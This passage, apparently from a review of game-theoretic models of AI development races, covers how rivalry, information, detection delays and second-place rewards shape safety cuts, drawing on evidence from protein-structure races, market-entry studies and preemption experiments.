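A tie at the middle level shows why. If both states wait for a safe version, each loses the race half the time, for an average harm of e/2. Suppose that deploying the weaker version now would settle the race 12% of the time, including a 1% chance of disaster. A state gains 0.12 × e/2 by avoiding a possible defeat and loses 0.01 through the added risk, so it waits if e is below 1/6, that is, if a disaster would be more than six times as bad as losing. As in the launch game with weekly dates, a state can't get ahead of its rival by moving only an instant sooner, so deploying first really does increase the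 danger.

Which state deploys too soon depends on enmity and on the laggard's ability. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's system would seldom work, the laggard waits. Catching up then increases the danger, because two tied states will both deploy the weaker version. If enmity is high and the laggard's system has a reasonable chance of winning, the laggard takes the risk of deploying it. Stafford and colleagues compare such a laggard to a runner who is too far behind to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting a corner. In this case catching up decreases the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance more safely.

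In this model, the risk of disaster can also deter states from deploying their most powerful version, so safety improvements can make a disaster more likely. In one example with e = 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version if it causes a disaster less than about 17% of the time. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too, with both using the safer version if they tie. Research that cut the risk of the powerful version from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements would reduce it, because both states would already always be deploying the most powerful version.

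These patterns also hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The main difference is that only a shared disaster gives a state a reason to deploy first in order to stop its rival from gambling. This reason resembles Tan's saviour premium.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who think an agreement to slow down is hopeless often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. A 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, disputes this. Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence. Winning is worth W, losing −W, and a loss of control −D to both. Whoever builds it loses control with probability q. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects (1 − q)W − qD, so it prefers to hold back alongside its rival if

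q > W / (W + D).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk is above 10%. The post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence would fail unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". In this model, 50% is the right threshold only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good.

Ash also argued that a side can't retaliate after its rival has built a superintelligence it controls. The post replies that the cost of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side whose rival holds back can avoid defeat by holding back too. This is correct, but the cost of losing does affect how much trust a side needs. Suppose q is 20% and D is nine times W. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than 44% likely to do so. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good,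 that figure rises to 62%.

The post also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects any arms-control agreement to be unstable because either side could easily break out of it. In a stag hunt, a side has no reason to break out if it is certain that its rival will hold back, but it may do so if it fears that the rival is about to break out. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strongest when neither side can check what the other is doing.

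The payoffs are also open to dispute. A commenter on the post said that some people might value winning as much as they fear doom, for instance if they expected superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. That would raise the threshold to 50%. The author replied that most decision-makers, at least in government, don't take life extension into account. Replying to another comment, the author said that if a losing side's unsafe AI could also cause doom, restraint could become the only equilibrium when the risk is high, as in Conitzer's game with added damage.

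An essay in Time argues that most people may care little whether Meta beats Microsoft, while the researchers and investors involved may care a lot. A race between companies can therefore be a prisoner's dilemma for the people running them, even if the public on every side would prefer a pause.

When each company bears its own risk, the size of that risk can also change the type of game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two careless companies earn more per round than two careful ones, so a single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Over the whole race, two careful companies expect 59 each, while two careless ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding a private setback. Carelessness therefore makes both worse off if the chance of a setback is above about 13%, although it remains tempting in every round.

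*Against racing to AGI* accepts that the case for racing has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma but rejects its payoffs, arguing that advocates may overestimate the benefits of winning. It adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. This second argument applies if a rival can see a slowdown and respond to it, but not in a prisoner's dilemma played once with simultaneous choices.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when racing isn't in their own interest, so the behaviour of AI companies doesn't settle the dispute. She imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. An observer would see a race, but a city whose horse contained soldiers would have done better to leave it outside.

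## Specifying what players know about each other

So far, each player in the launch game has known how fast its rival tests, when it launches, and that it will launch as soon as doing so is in its interest. Real developers are seldom sure of any of these things. The modeller therefore has to decide what each player knows about its rival's capability, actions and intentions. Giving players more information does not always make a race safer.

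### How capable the rival is

In the winner-takes-all launch game, the first launch comes at 0.50 between equally fast players but at 0.91 if one is ten times as fast as the other. A player who learns its rival's speed can therefore launch later if it expected a close race and finds its rival far behind, but must launch earlier if it expected a comfortable lead and finds that it has none.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, in a peer-reviewed article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, worked out when each effect is stronger. They kept the payoffs of Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which teams trade safety for speed, but added luck. A state's performance k is still its capability minus its safety level, but the first of two states now wins with probability

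exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when m is 2, to 65% when m is 6 and to 88% when m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the special case where m is infinite and the better performer always wins.

The model's equations give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is at its maximum and both states know both capabilities:

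| Decisiveness (m) | States are level | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 67% | 52% | 19% |
| 20 | 90% | 59% | 14% |

Evenly matched states each choose a safety level of 2/m, or complete safety if m is 2 or less. When small leads decide the race, states give up almost all caution if they know they are evenly matched, but keep much more if they know they are far apart. When luck matters more, evenly matched states are careful, and the remaining danger comes from a state that is behind and gambles.

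If each state knows only its own capability, it can't tell a close race from a lopsided one, so its caution varies less than it would under public knowledge. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high. In the article's main example, where capabilities range from 0 to 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the threshold is m = 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because states that know they are evenly matched quickly become more cautious as m falls. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about public knowledge of abilities therefore applies to races that small leads decide.

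This race is never safer when each state knows its own capability than when no state knows any capability, including its own. A state that doesn't know whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win a race it would otherwise lose or endanger one it would win anyway.

The danger grows if the loser's tests can also cause the disaster. If both states' safety levels count equally, two evenly matched states with m = 6 and maximum enmity choose half as much safety, and the risk rises from 67% to 83%. They choose less because each state slows itself down by being careful but gets only part of the benefit.

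Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cold war cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping the United States would give up the race as lost. The US Air Force already thought the Soviet Union was far ahead but couldn't see its real strength, and the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it set off the space race. South Africa hid its nuclear programme, assembled its first weapon in 1979, and provoked no such race. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to show how it works, and the missile case is more about how many weapons were built than how carefully.

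Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 American officials could forecast how long the work would take, and secrecy and haste had increased. If m rises as a technology matures, sharing information about capabilities is safest early on, when it is least clear who is ahead.

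### What the rival has done

If players in the winner-takes-all launch game see nothing until the race is over, each must pick a launch date without knowing whether its rival has already won. Each picks at random between 0.41 and 1, so that the other can't plan to launch just before it. The first launch comes at about 0.505 on average, hardly later than when players can see each other's launches. But 17% of the time both systems fail and nobody gets the prize, because a player who can't see its rival fail doesn't know that it has time to finish testing.

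When firms can stop racing, they also need to see whether their rivals have stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each stops for good. While either is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits, and the risk at each moment rises with the level of the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from what it has built. A firm earns more the further it gets and less the further its rival gets.

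A firm may be level with its rival and wrongly believe that the rival's technology is frozen. Continuing raises the firm's future profits at some rate but risks losing them all at the disaster rate. The firm stops when the disaster rate reaches the rate of profit growth. In one of the paper's examples, with time measured in years, progress raises a level firm's profits by 80% a year. The disaster rate starts at 20% a year and grows at 40% a year, so it reaches 80%, and the firm stops, after about 3.5 years.

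This date is a ceiling. If firms see each other stop immediately, nobody goes past it in any equilibrium. The proof works backwards:

1. Suppose one firm has stopped by the ceiling and the other is still going. The second firm's rival really is frozen, so the calculation above is now correct for it, and it stops at the ceiling.
2. Suppose both firms are still going when they reach the ceiling. If one stops, the other sees it and is in the position described in step 1, so it stops too. A firm that stops can therefore count on a safe future with a level rival.
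3. If the firm goes on instead, the best it could hope for is that its rival's technology stays where it is. Even then, going on would be worth less than stopping, by the definition of the ceiling. In reality the rival may also advance, which lowers the firm's profits and can prolong the danger. The firm therefore stops.

The argument extends to more than two firms, since each one that stops leaves a smaller group facing the same choice. The disaster matters in *Racing to Ruin* because a firm that stops makes its rival stop, but it cancels out in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* because the rival is about to deploy regardless of what the player does.

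Stopping at a ceiling can still be dangerous. In the example, a firm whose rival had never left the starting point would stop after 1.9 years, when the chance of disaster would be 44%. The paper shows that the leading firm always gets at least that far. In one equilibrium, both firms continue to the ceiling, where the chance is 78%, even though each sees everything and knows that the other is rational.

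The proof also requires stops to be permanent. If a firm could start again, its rival couldn't assume it would stay stopped. Fudenberg and Koh point out that threats to resume could then support a race beyond the ceiling, or lead both firms to stop well before it.

### When a stop takes time to notice

Suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger from its rival's progress. If the delay is long enough, a firm does better to keep racing.

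In another of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at 50% a year, its rival's lowers them at 25%, the disaster rate is 100% a year and the interest rate is 10%. Both firms would do best to stop at once, which would be worth ten years of current profits to each. Racing until disaster is worth only 1.18 years of profits. These are the values of stopping first, against a rival who races until it notices:

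| Average time to notice | Value of stopping first (years of current profits) |
|---|---|
| One month | 9.1 |
| One year | 4.7 |
| 15 years | 1.18 |
| Never | 0.74 |

If noticing takes more than 15 years on average, both firms racing until disaster is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain in that equilibrium. Both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium.

The 15 years come from the formula

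longest average delay = (λ − α + β) / (rα),

where λ is the disaster rate, α and β are the effects of a firm's own and its rival's progress on its profits, and r is the interest rate. If the disaster rate were 60% instead of 100%, the limit would be seven years. Firms therefore need faster news to cooperate over a less dangerous technology, because racing costs them less.

With faster detection, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. But each would prefer to stop second, since the firm that continues slightly longer gains ground, so they may pass the ceiling in a short war of attrition. Once detection is fast, the overshoot shrinks at least roughly in proportion to the average delay.

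### Whether the rival would ever stop

A player may see all of its rival's actions without knowing what the rival will do next. In the winner-takes-all launch game, suppose each player thinks there is a probability q that its rival has firmly decided to test until time 1. A player who hasn't made that decision then launches at a random date no earlier than (1 + q²)/2. If q is 10%, the earliest date is 0.505, barely later than the usual 0.50. The earliest date rises to 0.625 if q is 50%, and to 0.905, near the end of testing, if q is 90%.

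Fudenberg and Koh add a similar doubt to *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm is either rational or a type that never stops, and only the firm itself knows which. To cooperate, a rational firm can stop first and hope that its rival notices and follows, or both firms can stop at an agreed moment. Stopping together usually needs less trust, because a rational rival won't use the delay to gain ground. But it creates a new temptation to keep racing past the agreed moment and stop only after confirming that the rival did.

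For the example in the table above, these are the probabilities of a rational rival that each kind of cooperation needs:

| Average time to notice | Stopping together can work above | Stopping first can pay above |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7% | 30% |
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 15 months | 11% | 13% |

When trust is below the lower threshold, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Between the two thresholds, rational firms may either stop at once or race forever. Above the higher threshold, two rational firms seldom race forever, and the chance that they do falls quickly as trust rises. With an average delay of six months, that chance is at most 7% if each firm is 25% likely to be rational, and less than 1% if each is 50% likely.

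Faster detection moves the thresholds in opposite directions. It makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also reduces what a player loses by continuing to race while checking on the rival, which undermines the plan to stop together.

Suppose each firm thinks its rival is 8.3% likely to be rational. If a stop takes longer than about 2.3 years to notice, the firms can still stop together. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, checking on the rival before stopping is so tempting that nobody stops, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and cooperation is possible again. Cutting the detection time from three years to one would therefore remove the only good equilibrium. If each firm thought its rival was less than 4.7% likely to be rational, even instant detection wouldn't help.

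Clark (2026) reported this effect in *Import AI 468*, a newsletter on AI research, and drew the lesson "trust, but verify". The order matters in this model because, at middling levels of trust, the agreement breaks when a firm insists on verifying before it stops.

The trust thresholds are low because the example is extreme. Disaster is a year away on average, so even a small chance that the rival will respond is worth taking. If the disaster rate fell to 60% a year and noticing took six months, stopping first would need 19% trust instead of 8%. Some officials express much less trust than that. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says of pausing, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anyone certain of this is in the lowest zone, where better monitoring of China would change nothing unless it also changed that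 belief.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

*Racing to Ruin* assumes that the danger ends when both firms stop, but it also considers a technology that stays dangerous afterward. In that case, stopping only prevents the danger from increasing, so a severe but steady risk wouldn't lead either firm to stop. Firms that already face a high risk also have less left to protect.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can end a lasting risk. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed, and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm at full speed. There is danger whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, even if that firm has paused, and the danger ends when safety research catches up. Firms can therefore avoid the risk entirely by advancing exactly as fast as safety research.

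An invented example shows how the outcome depends on the danger. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 45%. Safety advances at half that speed, and the disaster rate is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety.

Each firm's profits grow at 5% a year if both race (the difference between 50% and 45%) and at 2.5% if both pace. When the disaster rate is below the 2.5-percentage-point difference in growth, both firms would rather race, so permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium.

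A firm that slows down while its rival races loses much more, giving up half of the growth from its own progress, or 25 points a year. A leader slows down in this situation only if the disaster rate is above 25%. Above that rate, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

Between 2.5% and 25%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither would slow down alone against a rival that always races, even though the loss from doing so can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until such a rival catches up gets a payoff only 1.5% lower than if it had kept racing.

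Faster progress in safety lowers both limits, since firms give up less by slowing to match it. If safety in the invented example advanced at 80% of full speed, the limits would be 1% and 10%. But when the danger grows steadily with the gap between firms and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms.

The strategy that keeps the firms at a safe pace from other starting points has them race when they start far ahead of safety, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of danger with no growth. A willingness to keep to a safe pace is therefore most useful before the gap opens.

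### Progress hidden inside the laboratory

These results assume that firms see each other's progress as it happens. But firms often have stronger systems than the ones they sell. In September 2026, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, Axios reported.

In the version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that hides progress until deployment, profits and danger also begin only at deployment. In the invented example with a two-year lag, a firm that secretly sped up would be ahead by one year's work at full speed when its rival found out. Once both were racing, that lead would make the firm's profits 57% higher than if both had started racing together.

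If discovery triggers a permanent race, these are the longest lags at which pacing can last:

| Disaster rate when ahead of safety | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 3% a year | 3.5 months |
| 5% a year | 16 months |
| 10% a year | 3.8 years |
| 20% a year | 12 years |
| 25% a year or more | Any lag |

If the danger is below 2.5% a year, the firms prefer to race however short the lag is. The danger therefore determines how much secrecy is compatible with an agreement. At 3% a year, firms that release new systems six months after building them couldn't sustain a safe pace unless they also showed each other their unreleased work.

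### Whether the danger starts before deployment

In *Racing to Ruin* and the main version of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the danger comes from developing the technology. In the version with a lag, the danger comes from deployment, as it does in the launch game and the model by Stafford and colleagues.

Whether development itself is dangerous affects how tempting secrecy is. If it were, a firm that secretly sped up would risk disaster throughout the lag, before it earned anything extra. At a disaster rate of 5% a year, speeding up at once and never slowing down would be worthwhile only if the lag were longer than 22 months, instead of 16, and at 10% a year it would never be worthwhile.

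The modeller also has to change what firms need to observe. If development is dangerous, a firm must be able to tell whether its rival has stopped work in the rival's laboratories. If only deployment is dangerous, it needs to observe only the rival's releases, which are public and much easier to see. But a firm that holds back a finished system can release it the next day, so its rival can't treat the firm as frozen. The proof of the ceiling doesn't carry over to such a firm, even if everyone can see that it hasn't released anything.

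Deployment can also create a danger that lasts until the firm withdraws the system. If nobody can recall the system, the version of *Racing to Ruin* with lasting risk fits better than the main one. A firm then has less reason to hold back its next release, because doing so leaves the existing danger in place.

### Warnings that look like tactics

A developer may also know something about the danger that its rival doesn't. Bobtcheff and colleagues found that firms that fear losing a race may hide bad news about their projects. Such firms may also exaggerate bad news to make a rival slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from 2026, studies this exaggeration. Each of two laboratories has a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

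A laboratory's warning may not persuade its rival, even if the warning is correct. Suppose two laboratories both start out thinking that a danger is 20% likely. The first has a perfect detector, but the second thinks the first is equally likely to be honest or to raise the alarm whatever it detects. After a warning, the second laboratory should think the danger only 33% likely. If it would pause only above 50%, it carries on. To pause, it would need to be more than 75% sure beforehand that the first laboratory was honest.

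It would help if the second laboratory had evidence of its own. Suppose it runs a rough test that raises the alarm 80% of the time when there is a danger and 20% of the time when there isn't. If that test also raises the alarm, the laboratory's estimate of the probability of danger rises from 33% to 67%, and it pauses. Similarly, in the 2026 model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. Showing only the most alarming evidence can backfire, because it makes the rival trust all shared evidence less.

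The model also describes a trap in which both laboratories fear losing their place in the race, so each requires too high a level of risk before it will act. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce joint action. More accurate detectors wouldn't be enough to solve this, because each laboratory could be convinced of the danger and still expect the other to carry on.

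## Checking the model against data

In the launch game, the launch date depends mainly on how much less second place is worth than first. Economists have measured that difference in science and in consumer markets, and experimenters have recorded when people move in preemption games played for money. There is much less data on AI companies, so a modeller has to use data from these other races and judge how well they apply to AI.

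### What second place is worth

The cleanest measurement comes from biologists racing to determine protein structures. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers must deposit a structure before a journal will publish it. It keeps each structure hidden until about the time of publication, usually for two to six months. If a second team deposits a structure of the same protein while the first is hidden, both teams have finished the work without seeing the other's result, and they differ only in whose structure is released first. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

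The losing paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of their combined total. If citations are the reward, the leader's share k is 0.56 and the launch date is 0.89, compared with 0.50 under winner-takes-all. The order of finish may not be perfectly random, but it is hard to predict. Obscure teams sometimes beat famous ones, and Hill and Stein adjusted for observable differences between teams.

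Reputation affects how citations are split, but it doesn't give a well-known laboratory more reason to hurry than an unknown one. When the two compete, the well-known laboratory gets 65% of the citations if it comes first and 54% if it comes second, while the unknown laboratory gets 46% if it comes first and 35% if it comes second. Each gains 11 percentage points by winning, so in the launch game both would start to prefer leading at the same date, 0.90.

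Scientists expect to lose much more than they do. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who predicted that a paper that came second would get 59% fewer citations. The biologists also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, but it is about 3% in the archive's records. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not". Because players act on what they believe, they would respond to the expected penalty of 59%, which corresponds to a k of 0.71 and a launch date of 0.71. They would cut testing by nearly 30%, although the real penalty justifies a cut of only 11%.

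In consumer markets the gap between first and second place is slightly larger than in these science races. Kalyanaram, Robinson and Urban (1995) reviewed marketing research in *Order of Market Entry*. They found that, for packaged consumer goods and prescription anti-ulcer drugs, a brand's market share is roughly the first brand's share divided by the square root of its own place in the order of entry. The second brand sells about 71% as much as the first, and the fourth sells half as much. With two brands, k is 0.59 and the launch date is 0.85. With three, the first brand has 44% of the market, and the launch date falls to 0.76.

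These conversions assume the total reward is fixed. If the second-place reward instead leaves the first prize unchanged, the same measurements give earlier dates.

| Evidence | Second reward as a share of the first | Launch date, fixed total | Launch date, second reward extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations in protein races | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Market share of two brands | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
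| What surveyed scientists expect | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The conversions also assume that the follower takes everything if the leader fails, but a rushed paper on a protein seldom fails outright. The date of 0.89 therefore describes how two developers would behave in the launch game if the rewards for first and second place were as unequal for them as for biologists. It is not a forecast of when biologists will publish.

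Citations and market shares are only part of what a player wins. A brand can gain market share at the expense of profit. Hill and Stein found that scientists who lose a race receive 20% fewer citations to their later work, and that novices who lose receive 34% fewer. A novice who cared only about those later citations would face a k of 0.60 and a launch date of 0.83.

The usual marketing samples also cover only brands that survived. Leaving out pioneers whose products failed is appropriate, since k is the leader's share when its system works. But the samples may also leave out pioneers whose products worked but lost to a later rival, which overstates the advantage of being first. Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi (1998) give examples of later entrants that overtook the first, including Samsung, which passed Amana in microwave ovens, and Tide, which passed Dreft in laundry detergent. If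 developers expected the second entrant to overtake the first, k would be below one half and each would wait for the other to launch.

Later brands usually sell less, and a worse product or weaker advertising doesn't fully explain why. In *Dynamic Effects of the Order of Entry on Market Share*, Urban and Kalyanaram followed 18 successful later entrants in eight categories of packaged goods between 1983 and 1988. They found that later entrants had a long-term disadvantage even after correcting for differences in quality and marketing effort.

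### Whether a short lead is worth anything

The undercutting in the launch game depends on the assumption that even the shortest lead earns the leader its full share. A modeller should check this assumption separately from the size of k.

In consumer markets, longer leads bring larger advantages. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* reports that pioneers' advantages grew with the time between entries across 34 categories of frequently purchased goods, and that second entrants had closed the gap after more than two decades. *Investigating the Relationship Between Time in Market and Pioneering Advantage* likewise links the advantage to a brand's time on the market as well as its order of entry. A k of 0.59 may therefore describe brands that led by years. It doesn't show that a firm would gain 59% of the market by entering a day before its rival. If a one-day lead would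 gain much less, firms have less reason to undercut each other's launch dates than the launch date of 0.85 implies.

Hill and Stein's races are better evidence on this point because both teams had finished before either published. Even narrow winners received 12 percentage points more of the citations than the losers, so a small lead has some value in that field. Much of the loss comes from where the papers are published. Scooped papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, and when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal, the difference in citations fell to 4%. Some journals now still consider a paper that came second if it arrives within a grace period, which should make narrow wins less valuable.

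Teams that lost before depositing their structures behaved somewhat like the follower in the launch game. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that lost after depositing, and they added structures, studied the protein's function or built on the winner's results. This work helped offset a penalty that grows with the delay. A follower's reward therefore depends partly on how it uses the extra time, whereas the launch game fixes that reward at 1 − k.

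### How long a lead lasts in AI

For an AI developer, k depends on data from early users, switching costs and how long a new model can sell at a higher price. An invented example can show which measurements a modeller needs.

Suppose a new model has a useful life of one year, monthly revenue is constant, and a rival releases an equally good model three months later. If customers switch freely and the two developers then split the market evenly, the leader gets all of the revenue for three months and half of it for nine, which is 62.5% of the total.

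| What happens after the launch | Leader's share (k) | Launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Rival arrives after one month, even split | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Rival arrives after three months, even split | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| The same, but the market pays twice as much per month until the rival arrives | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Rival arrives after three months, switching costs keep 70% of the market with the leader | 0.78 | 0.65 |
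| The same, but data from users raise the leader's later share to 90% | 0.93 | 0.54 |

Each date depends on an assumed length for the lead. The modeller needs to know how many customers leave once a rival matches the company's model and how fast prices fall, but test scores don't measure either. The rapid changes in model rankings during 2026 suggest that technical leads are short, which would favour the first two rows, but a company can keep customers after losing its technical lead.

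*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), another RAND report, examines when a lead in artificial general intelligence would fade and when it would grow. The model compares two economies by the quality of their AI, how widely they have deployed it and how much hardware they own. Better AI encourages wider deployment. Developers learn from that deployment how to improve the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. But imitation and the spread of technology work to close the gap.

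Whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on whether feedback widens it faster than imitation closes it. In an invented example, imitation closes 30% of the gap each year. If feedback adds 20% a year, a ten-point lead shrinks to about six points in five years. If feedback adds 40%, the lead grows to 16 points. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and found that leads grew in some and shrank in others. Rapid self-improvement by AI was enough to produce lasting dominance, but learning from deployment and reinvesting profits could also produce it.

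These simulations show what could happen, not how likely it is. They assume that AI can perfectly replace human labour and that developers can deploy it reliably, and they leave out loss of control. They also concern rival economies, not companies that sell similar products. In the launch game, k is close to 0.5 if a lead soon fades and close to 1 if it grows into dominance. If developers thought values of 0.55 and 1 were equally likely, they would behave as though k were 0.775 and launch at about 0.65. A small chance that the first model will dominate the market can therefore make developers launch earlier, even if most leads fade.

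### Preemption in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether people respond to these incentives as the theory predicts. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games*, had students compete to invest in a project whose value fluctuated randomly, rose on average, and could vanish at any moment. The first to invest received the project's value minus a private cost, and the others got nothing.

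According to their 2008 working paper, the 72 students each played ten rounds alone, then 25 in groups of three, then ten more alone. In each round the project started at a value of 50, and the computer drew each player's cost at random between 50 and 80. Players didn't learn whether a rival had invested until the round was over. The experimenters used two settings for the random process, one of which gave a lone investor more reason to wait.

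In theory, a lone player with a cost of 50 should invest when the project's value reaches 75 in one setting and 90 in the other. With two rivals, the same player should invest at about 60 or slightly less in both settings, because the risk of losing the project to one of them outweighs the chance that its value will rise.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Median value at investment, playing alone | About 80 | About 87 |
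| Median value at investment, with two rivals | 66–67 | 66–67 |

These medians include players at every cost level. As predicted, competition made players invest much sooner and removed the effect of the random process. The player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the player with the highest cost won less than 5%.

People playing alone, however, mostly invested before the best moment. For a player with the average cost of 65, the best thresholds were 97.5 and 117. Comparing competing players with ideal lone investors instead of real ones would have overstated how much of the haste rivalry caused. Researchers could make the same mistake with AI companies, since nobody knows how long a real company without rivals would test.

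The players also invested sooner as they gained experience. They tended to invest when the project's value exceeded their cost by a roughly constant margin. By the last competitive round, the fitted trend for this margin had fallen from 7.1 points to about 4.4 in one setting and from 7.8 to about 2.7 in the other. The best constant margin against the choices people actually made was 7.5. With practice, the players therefore came to invest too early to maximize their earnings, although their average earnings stayed close to the theoretical prediction.

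Theory predicted behavior well when waiting for the other player was the better choice. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which firms in an overcrowded market waited for each other to leave. Firms left at times surprisingly close to the model's predictions, and the less efficient firm tended to leave first.

### When players learn at different times

*Clock Games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2008) tests a race in which players don't know when their rivals learned the same information. Six traders hold an asset whose price rises by 2% every half second. At a random moment its true value stops growing, and each trader learns this after a different random delay. The first three to sell get the current price, and the others get the true value, which is lower by then. Waiting raises the price but increases the risk that three others will sell first.

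The experiment involved 192 students at the University of California, Berkeley, most of whom played 45 rounds. In the first version, the traders' notices arrived over a window of 90 half-second periods. The second version shortened the window to 50 periods, so a trader could guess more accurately what the others knew. The third used 90 periods again but showed traders every sale. The table gives average times, in half-second periods, for the later rounds.

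| | 90-period window | 50-period window | 90-period window, visible sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted wait after notice | 23 | 5 | 14 (first seller) |
| Observed wait, first seller | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| Observed wait, third seller | 12.3 | 6.7 | – |
| Predicted gap between sales | 13 | 7 | 1 |
| Observed gap, first to second sale | 23.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 |
| Observed gap, second to third sale | 15.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |

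As the model predicted, traders waited less when their rivals' knowledge was easier to guess, and when traders could see a sale, the others quickly sold too. Contrary to the model's prediction, making sales visible did not noticeably change how long the first seller waited.

The model also predicted the length of the waits poorly. With the longer window and hidden sales, traders sold much sooner than it predicted. Some of this difference is an artefact of averages that leave out traders who were still waiting when the round ended. But the round also ended sooner than predicted, 43 periods after the true value stopped growing instead of 62. As in the investment experiment, the theory predicted which changes would make people hurry better than it predicted exactly when they would act. This is a reason to have similarly limited confidence in a launch date of 0.67 as a forecast.

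### Rushed science

Biologists risk years of work, so their races have higher stakes than laboratory games played for a few dollars. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein also tested their prediction that scientists rush the most important projects. For each protein, they used facts known before the work began, such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would earn. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

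The more promising structures were four percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race. Teams completed them more than two months faster, and the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. The archive bases these scores on objective measures of how well a structure fits the experimental data.

Promising proteins might also be harder to work on, which could lower quality even without a race. Controlling for complexity made little difference to the result. Hill and Stein also looked at structural-genomics groups, whose government funders want them to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in journals, compared with more than 80% for other teams. If difficulty explained the link between promise and low quality, the link should have been just as strong among these groups, but it was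 weaker.

A survey experiment gives more direct evidence. Hill and Stein randomly assigned researchers in several fields to be told that a hypothetical project faced more or less competition. Researchers who believed competition was strong said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. Their answers describe intentions, but the random assignment rules out differences in difficulty as an explanation.

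The mistaken beliefs that *Scooped!* found could explain part of this rush. In the earlier example, the scientist with a 10% interest rate would publish after 1.7 years, at 82% of full quality, under the measured penalty of 21% for coming second. Under the 59% penalty that scientists expect, the same scientist would publish after 1.1 years, at 66%. A modeller who used only the measured penalty would underestimate how much the scientist rushes.

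### An AI race played by people

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, comes closest to putting people in an AI race. Its main analysis covers 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, a company chose either Safe development, which moved it one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned it more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 points.

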